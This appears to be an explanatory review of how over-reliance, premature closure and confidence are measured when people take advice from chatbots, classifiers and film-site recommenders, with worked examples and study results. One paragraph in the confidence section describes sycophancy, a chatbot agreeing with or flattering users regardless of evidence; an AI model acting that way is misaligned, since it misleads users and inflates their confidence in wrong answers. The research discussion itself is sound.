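# How AI systems shape what users expect, how far they rely on them and when they stop thinking

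## What over-reliance and premature closure mean, and how they are measured

Over-reliance on an AI system means following its output when the person would have done better not to. Premature closure means settling on an answer before adequately considering the evidence or the alternatives. Both can happen when people consult a chatbot, an AI summary at the top of a search page or a recommender system, which is software that ranks or rates items by predicting what a user will like. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human–computer interaction measure them mostly through experiments that compare what a person thought before receiving the advice with what they did afterwards.

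Suppose a woman's potted lemon tree is dropping yellow leaves, and she thinks there is about a 60% chance that she waters it too much. She asks a chatbot whose plant advice she has found good, and reads that the tree lacks iron. She buys an iron feed and ends the chat. If the trouble was overwatering, she over-relied on the chatbot, because her own idea was better than the one she adopted. Whatever the cause, she also stopped early, because she never looked at the roots, checked under the leaves for mites or asked what else turns lemon leaves yellow.

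Her *prior belief* is what she believed before she saw the output, and how strongly. She was 60% sure that the problem was overwatering. An *expectation* is a forecast about something still to come, such as her forecast of the quality of the chatbot's answer or a film-goer's guess at how much he will enjoy a film. *Confidence* is how sure a person says they are that an answer or belief is right. *Under-reliance*, the opposite of over-reliance, is rejecting or discounting AI output that would have improved the decision. She would have under-relied if the tree had lacked iron and she had ignored the reply and kept cutting back the water.

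Over-reliance and premature closure can each occur without the other. A person may accept the AI's first reply, look no further and happen to be right, which is premature closure without over-reliance. Someone else may spend an hour comparing sources and still follow the AI's bad advice over a better idea of their own, which is over-reliance without premature closure. People can also settle too early on their own first answer and dismiss the AI's correction.

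In this literature, reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The difference matters for measurement because a questionnaire is much easier to run than an experiment, but it records what people say about themselves, not what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's reported reliance on a system with their actual behaviour and found a correlation of 0.425. Reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with the advice, which makes it a weak guide to who over-relies.

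### Where the terms come from

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began studying over-reliance before chatbots existed, as automatic systems spread through cockpits and control rooms. They called the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking *automation bias*. For example, a pilot might act on a false alarm, or fail to act because no alarm had sounded. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguishes *misuse* (relying on automation too much) from *disuse* (relying on it too little). Later researchers added the term "algorithm aversion" for when people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether.

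Premature closure is a term from clinical medicine for settling on a diagnosis too soon. For example, a patient has a cough and fever in winter, when the ward is full of pneumonia cases, so the doctors diagnose pneumonia and never consider a clot in the lung. Their error is to stop looking, which can happen without any machine. Psychologists study one motive for stopping early, which they call *need for closure*, a term associated mainly with Arie Kruglanski. It is the desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, over continued uncertainty. Some people have more of it than others, and it tends to rise with time pressure and fatigue. A fluent, definite reply within seconds satisfies that desire with very little effort. Only experiments can settle whether a chatbot does so more than a search engine or a confident friend.

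### Why agreement with an AI proves little

Suppose an AI system correctly answers 80 of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. A person working alone gets 60% right, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. On average, both are right on 48 questions, only the AI is right on 32, only the person is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. With only two possible answers, they give the same one when both are wrong, so they agree on 56 questions and disagree on 44.

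If the person ignores the AI completely, her answers still match the AI's on 56 of the 100 questions. A researcher who had only the two sets of answers would record 56% agreement, even though there was no reliance. A common way of measuring over-reliance has the same flaw. It takes the questions the AI got wrong and counts how often the person's final answer was also wrong. Here that is 8 out of 20, which gives an "over-reliance rate" of 40% for a person who did not use the AI at all.

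Following the advice is often sensible. With the same numbers, the AI is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements (73%). Unless something in a question hints at who is right, the person does best to take the AI's answer every time, even though she gives up 12 correct answers of her own. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that if a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow it when it performs better than they do on average, and never when it performs worse. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern that a person can learn to spot. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how accuracy depends on a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and on their willingness to take it. In this model, more willingness helps when the AI is much better than the human, and a neutral attitude works best when the two are equally accurate.

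Checking an answer also takes effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) summarises an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh that effort against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about lemon trees one time in five, half an hour of reading would catch half of those errors, and each error wastes an £8 bottle of iron feed. The reading then saves 80 pence on average. It would be worth far more if the question were about a drug dose. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less when explanations were easier to use for checking, and engaged with explanations more when a correct answer paid more. These results fit a choice about effort better than blind faith, though people can misjudge the effort or the risk.

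Better systems do not remove the problem. If the AI in the example were right on 95 questions, it would be right on 38 of the 41 disagreements, and a person with no other clue would have even more reason to defer. Total mistakes would fall from 20 to 5, but a person who always deferred would catch none of those 5. *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2026) draws a related implication from its framework, that improving accuracy alone may make over-reliance worse.

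### First answer, advice, final answer

To find out whether advice changes people's answers, researchers ask participants a question, show them the advice and then ask again. Psychologists call this design a judge–advisor system, with the participant as the judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this kind of sequence.

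For numerical answers the standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a drive takes 3 hours, a chatbot answers 5 hours, and the person changes the guess to 4, the weight given to the advice is (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person did not change the guess, 1 means they fully adopted the advice, and a negative value means they moved away from it. When the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen earlier measures with their limitations. It gives the formula with absolute values in the numerator and denominator, so a move toward the advice and an equal move away from it get the same score.

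Whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on the true answer. The advice helped if the drive really takes 5 hours and did harm if it takes 3. In the ideal case, where the person's errors and the AI's are independent and centre on the truth, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, that is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, so someone who splits the difference gives the advice too little weight. A positive weight may reflect reasoned revision, *anchoring* or both. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on later judgments, even when it carries no information. Only a comparison group that sees an arbitrary number can separate anchoring from reasoned revision.

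When people choose between categories (fake or genuine, ill or well), they cannot move partway towards the advice, so researchers count outcomes instead. Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. The person then either switches to the advice or keeps the first answer, which gives four possible outcomes. The last two columns of the table show these outcomes for two invented users of the AI that gets 80 questions right. User A follows the AI 80% of the time, at random, and otherwise keeps her own answer. User B always follows it. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

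| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name of the outcome | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 25.6 | 32 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 6.4 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 2.4 | 0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 9.6 | 12 |

Two ratios follow from the counts:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

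relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

User A scores 25.6 ÷ 32 = 0.8 on the first ratio and 2.4 ÷ 12 = 0.2 on the second. User B scores 1 and 0. Someone who followed the AI only where it was right would score 1 on both. The two ratios add to 1 for anyone who follows the AI at random, whatever the rate, so a sum above 1 indicates that a person can tell good advice from bad. Everyone also answers another 48 questions correctly, which brings the total to 76 correct answers for user A, 80 for user B and 92 for someone who followed the AI only where it was right.

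Reporting the ratios separately is useful because a change in the interface may affect only one of them. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a classifier. Highlighting the words behind each prediction raised relative AI reliance, meaning that people accepted more of the good advice. According to Casolin and colleagues, it made no significant difference to relative self-reliance, which measures how often people resisted bad advice.

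Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. User A abandons a correct answer for a wrong one 9.6 times. Her over-reliance is 80% as a share of the 12 cases where that could happen, but 16% as a share of the 60 questions she first got right. The older measure counts every wrong answer she gives on the 20 questions the AI got wrong, which makes it 88%. *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia, 2026) addresses this problem by rewriting the existing measures as probabilities and calculating all of them on one synthetic dataset. Researchers also use different names for the same behaviour, and a table in Casolin and colleagues' paper compares three sets of terms. In one set, dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one is "beneficial over-reliance", while Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance.

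Studies that measure both over-reliance and under-reliance don't always find more over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the opportunities to gain from it, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages have different bases, so the comparison is only suggestive. Campagner and colleagues found under-reliance among medical professionals when they applied their own measures to four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In the study of MRI scans, the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they switched to the correct answer. Rates of agreement between clinicians and AI, which were as high as 81%, would not have revealed this on their own.

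Asking for a first answer also has a drawback. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice already agree, because the person may just be repeating their own judgment. This omission matters for the study of premature closure because people have little reason to reconsider a wrong answer that the AI has confirmed. In the invented example, the ratios leave out 56 questions, including the 8 on which the person and the AI are both wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, under-reliance rose to 64.5% where one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer.

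The first answer may also be an unreliable baseline. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after advice, over repeated trials. They noticed that interacting with the AI could influence people's answers on later patients even before they saw its advice. If people pick up a system's habits in this way, their first answers gradually come to reflect its influence, so comparing answers before and after advice increasingly understates that influence.

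Experimenters often use *seeded errors*, wrong AI answers placed on purpose to see whether people catch them. The classifier for the hotel reviews was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough errors to count. They told participants nothing specific about its performance, so a participant who had reasonably come to treat the tool as good would look badly over-reliant in that sample. Most participants in this field are also amateurs at the task. Raees and Papangelis found novices in 20 of their 22 studies, so much less is known about how doctors or lawyers treat advice on their own subject.

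### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

User A scores 76 and the AI alone scores 80, so it seems she should have followed it more. But more of her avoidable mistakes came from accepting bad advice (9.6) than from rejecting good advice (6.4), so it also seems she should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find this contradiction in published experiments and trace it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. That definition depends on hindsight, whereas a person deciding whether to accept an answer has only the evidence available at the time.

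Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It is 80% for user A and 100% for user B. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows the relevant probabilities and picks the answer with the higher expected score. The rational decision-maker's score is the *benchmark*, and their reliance level is the appropriate one. A person above that level over-relies on the AI, and a person below it under-relies. The *baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it.

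The shortfall from the benchmark has two parts. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal user would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does. *Discrimination loss* is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Suppose first that each question contains enough clues for a perfect reasoner to see who is right. The baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 92, which the ideal user reaches by following the AI on 32 of the 44 disagreements, a reliance level of 73%. Both real users are above that level, so both over-rely. An ideal user made to follow the AI at user A's rate of 80% would accept 35.2 pieces of advice, the 32 good ones and 3.2 bad ones, and score 88.8. User A's reliance loss is therefore 92 − 88.8 = 3.2 points, and her discrimination loss is 88.8 − 76 = 12.8 points. User B always follows the AI, and at that rate the ideal user would also score 80. His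 reliance loss is therefore 12 points and his discrimination loss is zero. The zero doesn't show good judgment, because someone who accepts all advice never has to tell good advice from bad.

Guo and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 12 points here. User A loses 0.27 of the gap to reliance and 1.07 to discrimination. Her losses exceed the whole gap because she does worse than she would by always following the AI. User B loses exactly the whole gap, all of it to reliance.

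Now suppose that the questions give no clue about when the AI is wrong. The best strategy is to follow the AI every time, so the benchmark drops to 80 and the appropriate reliance level rises to 100%. (The fractions are now undefined, since the gap between baseline and benchmark is zero.) User B loses nothing. User A loses 4 points, all through reliance, and this time through *under*-reliance. Her behaviour has not changed, so whether she relies too much or too little depends on what a careful person could have noticed in the questions.

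The benchmark is hard to estimate in practice when every case is a different text, because no case repeats and nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases like the one at hand. Guo and colleagues place the benchmark between a generous estimate, which assumes a perfect reasoner could have foreseen the outcomes in the data, and a cautious one, which groups similar cases together. The generous estimate corresponds to the 92 in the example and tends to make discrimination loss look large. They used it for their main results and confirmed the conclusions with the cautious estimate.

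Bansal and colleagues found that people answering law-school admission questions with an AI did better than either alone, but that explanations brought no further gain, and they suspected over-reliance. In a reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss, so these users needed help seeing which answers were doubtful, and making them warier in general would have done little good. The reanalysis of an earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than its users that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. That experiment therefore had little chance of showing that a person and an AI together beat the AI alone.

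The same split helps in interpreting newer results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people followed the advice somewhat more often whether it was right or wrong, with no difference in the effect between the two, so they were no better at picking out the errors. The *override rate*, the share of AI answers that people reject after seeing them, was 40.0% on wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

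Campagner and colleagues object that the appropriate reliance level captures the adoption of good advice but leaves out the rejection of bad advice. The objection is fair when the level is used alone, since a person can follow the AI's advice at exactly the right rate but in entirely the wrong cases. Discrimination loss is meant to capture this error. A more serious limit, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that the framework only allows a choice between one's own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who reads both and arrives at a third.

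One of their reanalyses also bears on experimental design. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw it with the question. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss. So asking for a first answer records a baseline but also acts as a mild form of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. Laboratory users who must answer first may therefore rely on AI somewhat better than people at home, who usually just ask.

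### Measuring confidence

Researchers measure confidence by asking people how sure they are, often as a percentage. They then check its *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A person who claims 90% certainty on 20 answers and gets 14 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Measuring calibration requires many answers, and good calibration doesn't show that people can tell which of their answers are wrong. Someone who reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated.

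Confidence ratings taken before and after the advice show how it changed a person's certainty, including in the agreement cases that the reliance ratios leave out. But a rise in confidence can be justified. In the invented example, the person starts with a 60% chance of being right. If the AI agrees with her, that chance rises to 48 in 56, or 86%. If it disagrees, the chance that her own answer is right falls to 12 in 44, or 27%. It would therefore be a mistake for her confidence to stay at 60% in both cases.

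The calculation assumes that the AI reached its answer independently. *Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the evidence, violates that assumption. If a chatbot would have agreed with either answer, its agreement is not evidence about which one is right, and the user's confidence should stay at 60%. Raising it to 86% is an error, but no reliance ratio can detect it because the user's answer didn't change.

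### Measuring when people stop

Closure is harder to measure than reliance because researchers must detect what a person did not do, such as look for a second source or another diagnosis. They use four main indirect measures.

| What they record | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Suspended answers: how often people choose "I don't know" | Some people guess where others abstain, and an abstention may be laziness as easily as caution |
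| Alternatives considered: how many other answers people name or test | People may think of alternatives they never mention, and asking for a list prompts them to make one |
| Sources opened: clicks on links, pages visited | An opened page may go unread, and a reader may already know the source |
| Session ended: when the search stops, and after how many questions | A quick exit may mean that the answer was good, or that the person will carry on elsewhere |

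*Suspending judgment*, the most direct of the four, means declining to answer because one does not know enough. Measuring it requires a test that treats "I don't know" as a respectable answer, as a film quiz can and most school-style tests do not. If people abstain less when they have an AI at hand, that may be a gain, because they may be answering more since they know more. Fewer abstentions are worrying when correct answers do not rise to match.

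None of these counts is enough to show that closure was *premature*. Searching further takes time, like checking, so stopping early on a trivial question is sensible. To call a stop premature, a researcher has to show that more searching would probably have changed the answer and that the answer mattered enough to justify the time. Experiments can approach this by putting a better answer one click or one test away and counting how many people find it. Logs of real searches include clicks and exit times, but rarely the correct answer or what the person believed when they stopped.

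### Conversations with no first answer

All the reliance measures described so far require a point at which the person has one answer, the AI has another, and a third party knows which is right. Ordinary chatbot use often meets none of these conditions. For example, a man who asks for help with a letter to his landlord has no draft of his own. Over ten exchanges, he accepts one suggestion, rewrites another, and lets the chatbot's framing of the dispute shape everything that follows.

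In their position paper, Ibrahim and colleagues trace the difficulty to three features of language models. People use them over many turns, so influence builds up without any single point of acceptance. Their output is long text, and a reader may adopt one claim, doubt the next and borrow the overall structure. They also have so many uses that no single standard of success fits them all. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes the last point about personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer against which a seeded error would count as wrong.

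Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the finished text by counting edits or scoring similarity of meaning, and could track which suggestions users adopt turn by turn to see whether early ones anchor later choices. They could record clicks on sources and follow-up questions as signs of checking. These also measure closure, with the same weaknesses. Where the truth is known, researchers could plot a calibration curve for behaviour, showing how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right.

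Their boldest proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal, and under-reliance would mean failing without the model when only relying on it would have succeeded. This suits decisions about a job or a quarrel, where there is no correct answer to check against, but it judges reliance in hindsight, which Guo and colleagues objected to. Good advice sometimes turns out badly, and a person who followed it would count as over-reliant because of bad luck. The definition of under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the person had relied on the model, which a single case can't show.

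Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is still limited and often consists of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. They took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had three language models label those that involved over-reliance. The number of such reports has grown as AI has spread, but this count can't establish how often reliance leads to harm, because the database doesn't record the occasions when people relied on an AI and came to no harm.

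*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to measure reliance when there is no first answer to compare against. The method records a person's screen and keystrokes during a task, divides the work into steps, and uses a simulation to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed to do the AI-assisted parts alone. If the real work took *n* steps and the simulated version without AI takes *m*, the score is (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*, the fraction of the work that the tool saved. Forty freelance developers built small web applications with AI tools, half with a limit of one hour and half with four. People rely on tools more under time pressure, so a sound measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score was 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the four-hour group. The share of AI-written code that developers kept was also higher in the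 one-hour group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and self-reported mental load hardly differed between the groups.

The score depends entirely on an imagined workflow. Human raters found more than 85% of the sampled steps plausible, but the workflow assumes an average worker, so an expert who would have needed three steps is credited with the same savings as a beginner who would have needed twelve. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance. Developers who offloaded more generally did worse on a quiz about their finished code, but one group with moderate to high offloading scores understood their code well. They had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

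## Predicted ratings on a film site

Before watching a film, users of a film site have some idea of how much they will enjoy it. The site shows its own prediction in stars, and afterwards users can rate the film on the same scale. An open conversation with a chatbot usually lacks this arrangement, which researchers were using to study how software shapes expectations long before chatbots were common. Most of the experiments in this section date from 2013 to 2023. The question behind the later chatbot studies, whether people learn from a system's output or are just pulled towards it, began with these experiments.

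### From past ratings to a predicted score

Many recommender systems use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's ratings with the help of other people's. One version compares films. Two films count as similar if the people who rated both tended to rate them alike. Suppose a user gave film A 5 stars and film B 2 stars, and an unseen film C has a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. The prediction is the average of her own ratings, weighted by similarity:

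(0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 4.4 stars

Another version, *matrix factorisation*, describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the software multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds up the products. It adjusts the numbers until these predictions are as close as possible to the known ratings, and can then do the same for any film the user has not rated.

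A site can show the predicted score, or it can sort the unseen films by score and show only the top of the list. MovieLens, a noncommercial site founded in 1997 that recommends films but does not stream them, does both. The first row of its home page shows eight "top picks", each with a poster, a title and a predicted rating for that user. Someone who has never heard of film C sees 4.4 stars and has an expectation before watching it. A place among the top picks would raise expectations even without the number, because it implies a high score.

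### Six months of beliefs about unseen films

A recommendation can win viewers for a film by bringing it to their attention (exposure) and by giving them information about whether they would like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these two effects with a field experiment on MovieLens. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them, in order, into sets of three. They randomly assigned one film in each set to be held out of the experiment, one to be only shown and one to be available for recommendation. This gave each user three groups of 250 films with nearly the same predicted ratings, and only films available for recommendation could appear among the top picks.

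The researchers invited 4,572 active users who had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films. Of these, 1,452 enrolled, and the main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. Data collection ran from spring to the end of October 2021. When users returned to the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films, without predicted ratings or a link to further details. For each film they had not seen, users predicted their own rating and said how certain they were on a five-point scale. The researchers converted these certainty answers into an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. The next survey repeated four of the films, two of which the site had recommended in the meantime, so the researchers could compare how beliefs changed with and without a recommendation.

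On average, the ratings people expected to give matched the ones they gave after watching. Their predictions were further off when they had said they were unsure.

| Group | What users saw | Films watched | Details page opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | nothing from the experiment | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Merely shown | title and poster in a survey | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Recommended | a place among the top picks with a predicted rating, and often the survey too | 3.2% | 5.6% |

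Recommending a film added 1.8 percentage points to its chance of being watched, on top of the 0.2 points from showing it. (Aridor and colleagues' introduction gives the 1.8 points as the difference from the held-out films, but their regression adds them to the effect of showing.) These figures use the stricter of two measures of viewing. On the looser measure, which counts any new rating, showing a film added 1.1 points and recommending it added another 1.3. The survey probably prompted some people to rate films they had seen long before.

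Some of the 1.8-point difference in viewing may have come from more and better exposure rather than from information. Films that were merely shown appeared in a survey where nobody could click on them, while recommended films also appeared on the home page, one click from their trailers.

The survey answers are a more direct test, and they changed very little. Uncertainty was measured on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, where one step is 0.25. On average, a recommendation lowered uncertainty by 0.004 and brought the expected rating 0.015 stars closer to the site's prediction, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. An effect appeared only among people who had been unsure to begin with. For someone at the maximum of the uncertainty scale, the estimated effect was a fall of 0.017 in uncertainty and a move of 0.055 stars towards the prediction.

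The measured changes in belief are too small to explain the extra viewing. In the same data, an extra star of expected rating was associated with about a 1-percentage-point higher chance of watching, and moving from complete uncertainty to complete certainty was associated with an increase of about 3 points. Even for the most uncertain users, the measured changes would predict about 0.1 points of extra viewing, but the researchers found 1.8. However, users who watched a film straight after the recommendation were missing from the second measurement because they no longer had an expectation to report, and their beliefs may have changed most. The data therefore rule out a broad shift in users' expectations, but not a large shift among the few who went on to watch.

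Recommendations also prompted people to look further. Users opened the details page for 5.6% of recommended films and 1.5% of those merely shown. People who opened a page between two surveys became more certain and moved about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction, but they chose to open it, so this comparison is not randomised. Looking further is the reverse of premature closure for the recommended film. The figures do not show whether users spent less time on other films.

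*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the paper, concludes that information has a stronger influence than exposure, particularly among less experienced consumers. This fits the pattern among uncertain users, since newcomers have more to learn. However, Aridor and Gonçalves (2024), who released a larger MovieLens dataset of beliefs about unseen films, report that the people who answer are not a random selection and that the answers cover only part of the catalogue.

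### Scores altered on purpose

People's ratings can match a site's predictions even when the predictions don't influence them, so experimenters alter the displayed score at random. Suppose the system predicts that viewers will give a television programme 3.5 stars. One group sees 4.5, another sees 2.5, and both watch it. Since the alteration contains no information about the programme, any difference between their average ratings must come from the number on the screen.

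This still doesn't separate anchoring from learning, because participants don't know that the score is false, and before watching it is reasonable to expect more from a programme marked 4.5. Asking for their ratings after the programme makes it possible to tell the two apart, because viewers then have their own experience to go on, and a forecast of their enjoyment should no longer matter much.

In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review a series of their own experiments in which raising or lowering the displayed score by one star moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. At that rate, the two groups in the invented example would end up 0.7 stars apart. The effect appeared with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, and with both invented scores and a real system's predictions that the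 researchers had shifted. It also appeared whether people were rating films they remembered from the past or programmes that had just ended.

The ratings also affected how much people would pay. In one set of experiments, participants named their own price for songs, up to 99 cents, and each added star raised that price by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to the song first. They can't simply have copied the number, since they saw stars and answered in cents.

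The shift could still be learning if people are unsure even about what they have just enjoyed and so sensibly lean on the forecast. The formula for the best weight on advice gives 0.35 if people's own errors account for 35% of the combined variance, which would make their typical error about 0.73 times the system's. If the system typically misses by one star, viewers would have to misjudge their own enjoyment by nearly three quarters of a star. That is perhaps plausible for a half-remembered film but hard to believe for a joke they have just read, so much of the shift looks like pull. Ratings alone can't exclude a third possibility, that a high score puts people in the mood to enjoy the programme. In that case their rating is accurate, and the score has changed the experience itself.

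Several of the group's other results bear on the choice between these accounts:

- *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 paper on the first three laboratory experiments, reports that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. A bare number should pull regardless of its source, so trust must play some part.
- Average ratings from other users moved people about as much as personal predictions did, but showing both together moved them no further. Someone who treated the two as separate pieces of evidence should have moved more.
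- None of seven ways of displaying the score removed the effect. Graphics produced a smaller shift than equivalent numbers when people answered in numbers. The information was the same, so this difference points to pull.
- A list of top picks without scores produced no detectable shift in later ratings, even though a place on the list implies a high score.

People seem to give the score some weight as evidence and to keep doing so when they no longer need it. Something similar may happen without any recommendation. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, analysed about a million MovieLens ratings and adjusted them for how good each film was and how generous each user was. More than 70% of users still tended to follow a high rating with another high one and a low rating with another low one, compared with fewer than half in randomly reordered data. Yang and colleagues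 attribute this to anchoring, but the data are observational, and a user who rates five favourite westerns in a row would produce the same pattern.

The laboratory effect is far larger than any in the field experiment. If MovieLens users had moved a third of the way to the site's prediction, a one-star gap would have shrunk by about a third of a star. The average change was 0.015, and larger gaps did not shrink noticeably more. Participants in one experiment answered questions about films they hadn't seen, and those in the other about things they had. The field participants also answered at a later visit, when the score was no longer on the screen. An effect that fades once the number is out of sight would fit both results, but Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month.

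### When shifted ratings become training data

Recommender systems learn from the ratings people give after watching, so an error in the displayed score can influence those ratings and, through them, the next prediction. Suppose everyone would honestly give a film 3 stars, but the first viewer clicks 4 by mistake, and the site shows each new viewer the average so far. If viewers shift their ratings towards the displayed average by 0.35 stars for each star of difference, the second viewer gives 3.35 and the average becomes 3.675. In this simple case the error fades, but slowly. After ten ratings the average is about 3.25, whereas independent ratings would have brought it down to 3.1. After a hundred, the remaining error is still more than five times what it would have been with independent ratings.

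The site would also overestimate its own accuracy. If it predicts 4 stars and the viewer answers 3.35, it records an error of 0.65 when the true error was 1. Adomavicius and colleagues call the underlying problem *preference pollution* and warn that it lets someone with a stake in a product raise its ratings by tampering with the score displayed for it.

Researchers use simulation because real systems have thousands of items and users whose choices depend on the predictions. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, fed shifted ratings back into a simulated recommender over time. The shifts affected how well the items users consumed suited them and how varied those items were. Large shifts did disproportionately more damage than small ones, and the damage was greatest for less popular and less distinctive items.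 Deliberate tampering substantially increased the damage and had lasting effects, even when it involved only a few items for a short time. These results depend on how the simulated users behave, and the shift is taken from laboratory experiments that measured it over minutes.

Recommendations distort which films get rated, as well as the ratings themselves. People mostly rate what they watch, and MovieLens users watched recommended films more than twice as often as similar films that the site had only shown them. A recommender therefore collects most of its evidence about its own suggestions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds in simulations that how often users accept recommendations mainly affects how varied their consumption is at the start, and has less effect on how that variety changes over the long run.

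The design of the rating buttons also affects ratings. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, studied a music app that plays 30-second clips and requires a rating for each. Users could originally click "like" as soon as a clip began, but the app then introduced delays of 3 seconds for "dislike", 6 for "like" and 12 for "super-like". Before the change, how generously a user tended to rate songs predicted a given rating about four times as strongly as other people's opinion of the song. Afterwards the ratio was about 2.4, so the ratings had become somewhat more informative about the music. In a randomised follow-up, a longer wait for the "like" button reduced the share of likes, but users who had already waited nine seconds often waited three more and gave a "super-like" instead. At least some of the change therefore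 came from the inconvenience of waiting rather than from more careful listening.

### Reasons, ratings and better choices

A score conveys less than a few sentences about why someone might enjoy a film. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, gave 129 people twelve choices, each among three films they hadn't seen. One film in each set came from the top third of the person's predicted ranking, one from the middle and one from the bottom. A neutral explanation listed two merits and two faults taken from real reviews. In the biased conditions, the explanation for one randomly chosen film listed three or four merits and correspondingly fewer faults, or the reverse.

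With neutral explanations, people chose the top-ranked film 40% of the time, the middle one 28% and the bottom one 32%. A favourable explanation raised the bottom film's share to 38%, and an unfavourable one lowered the top film's share to 37%. The middle film's share changed most, rising from 28% to 42% with a favourable explanation. Most of these estimates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller changes could be noise. Lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons tended to have more effect than the same points written as fluent prose by a language model.

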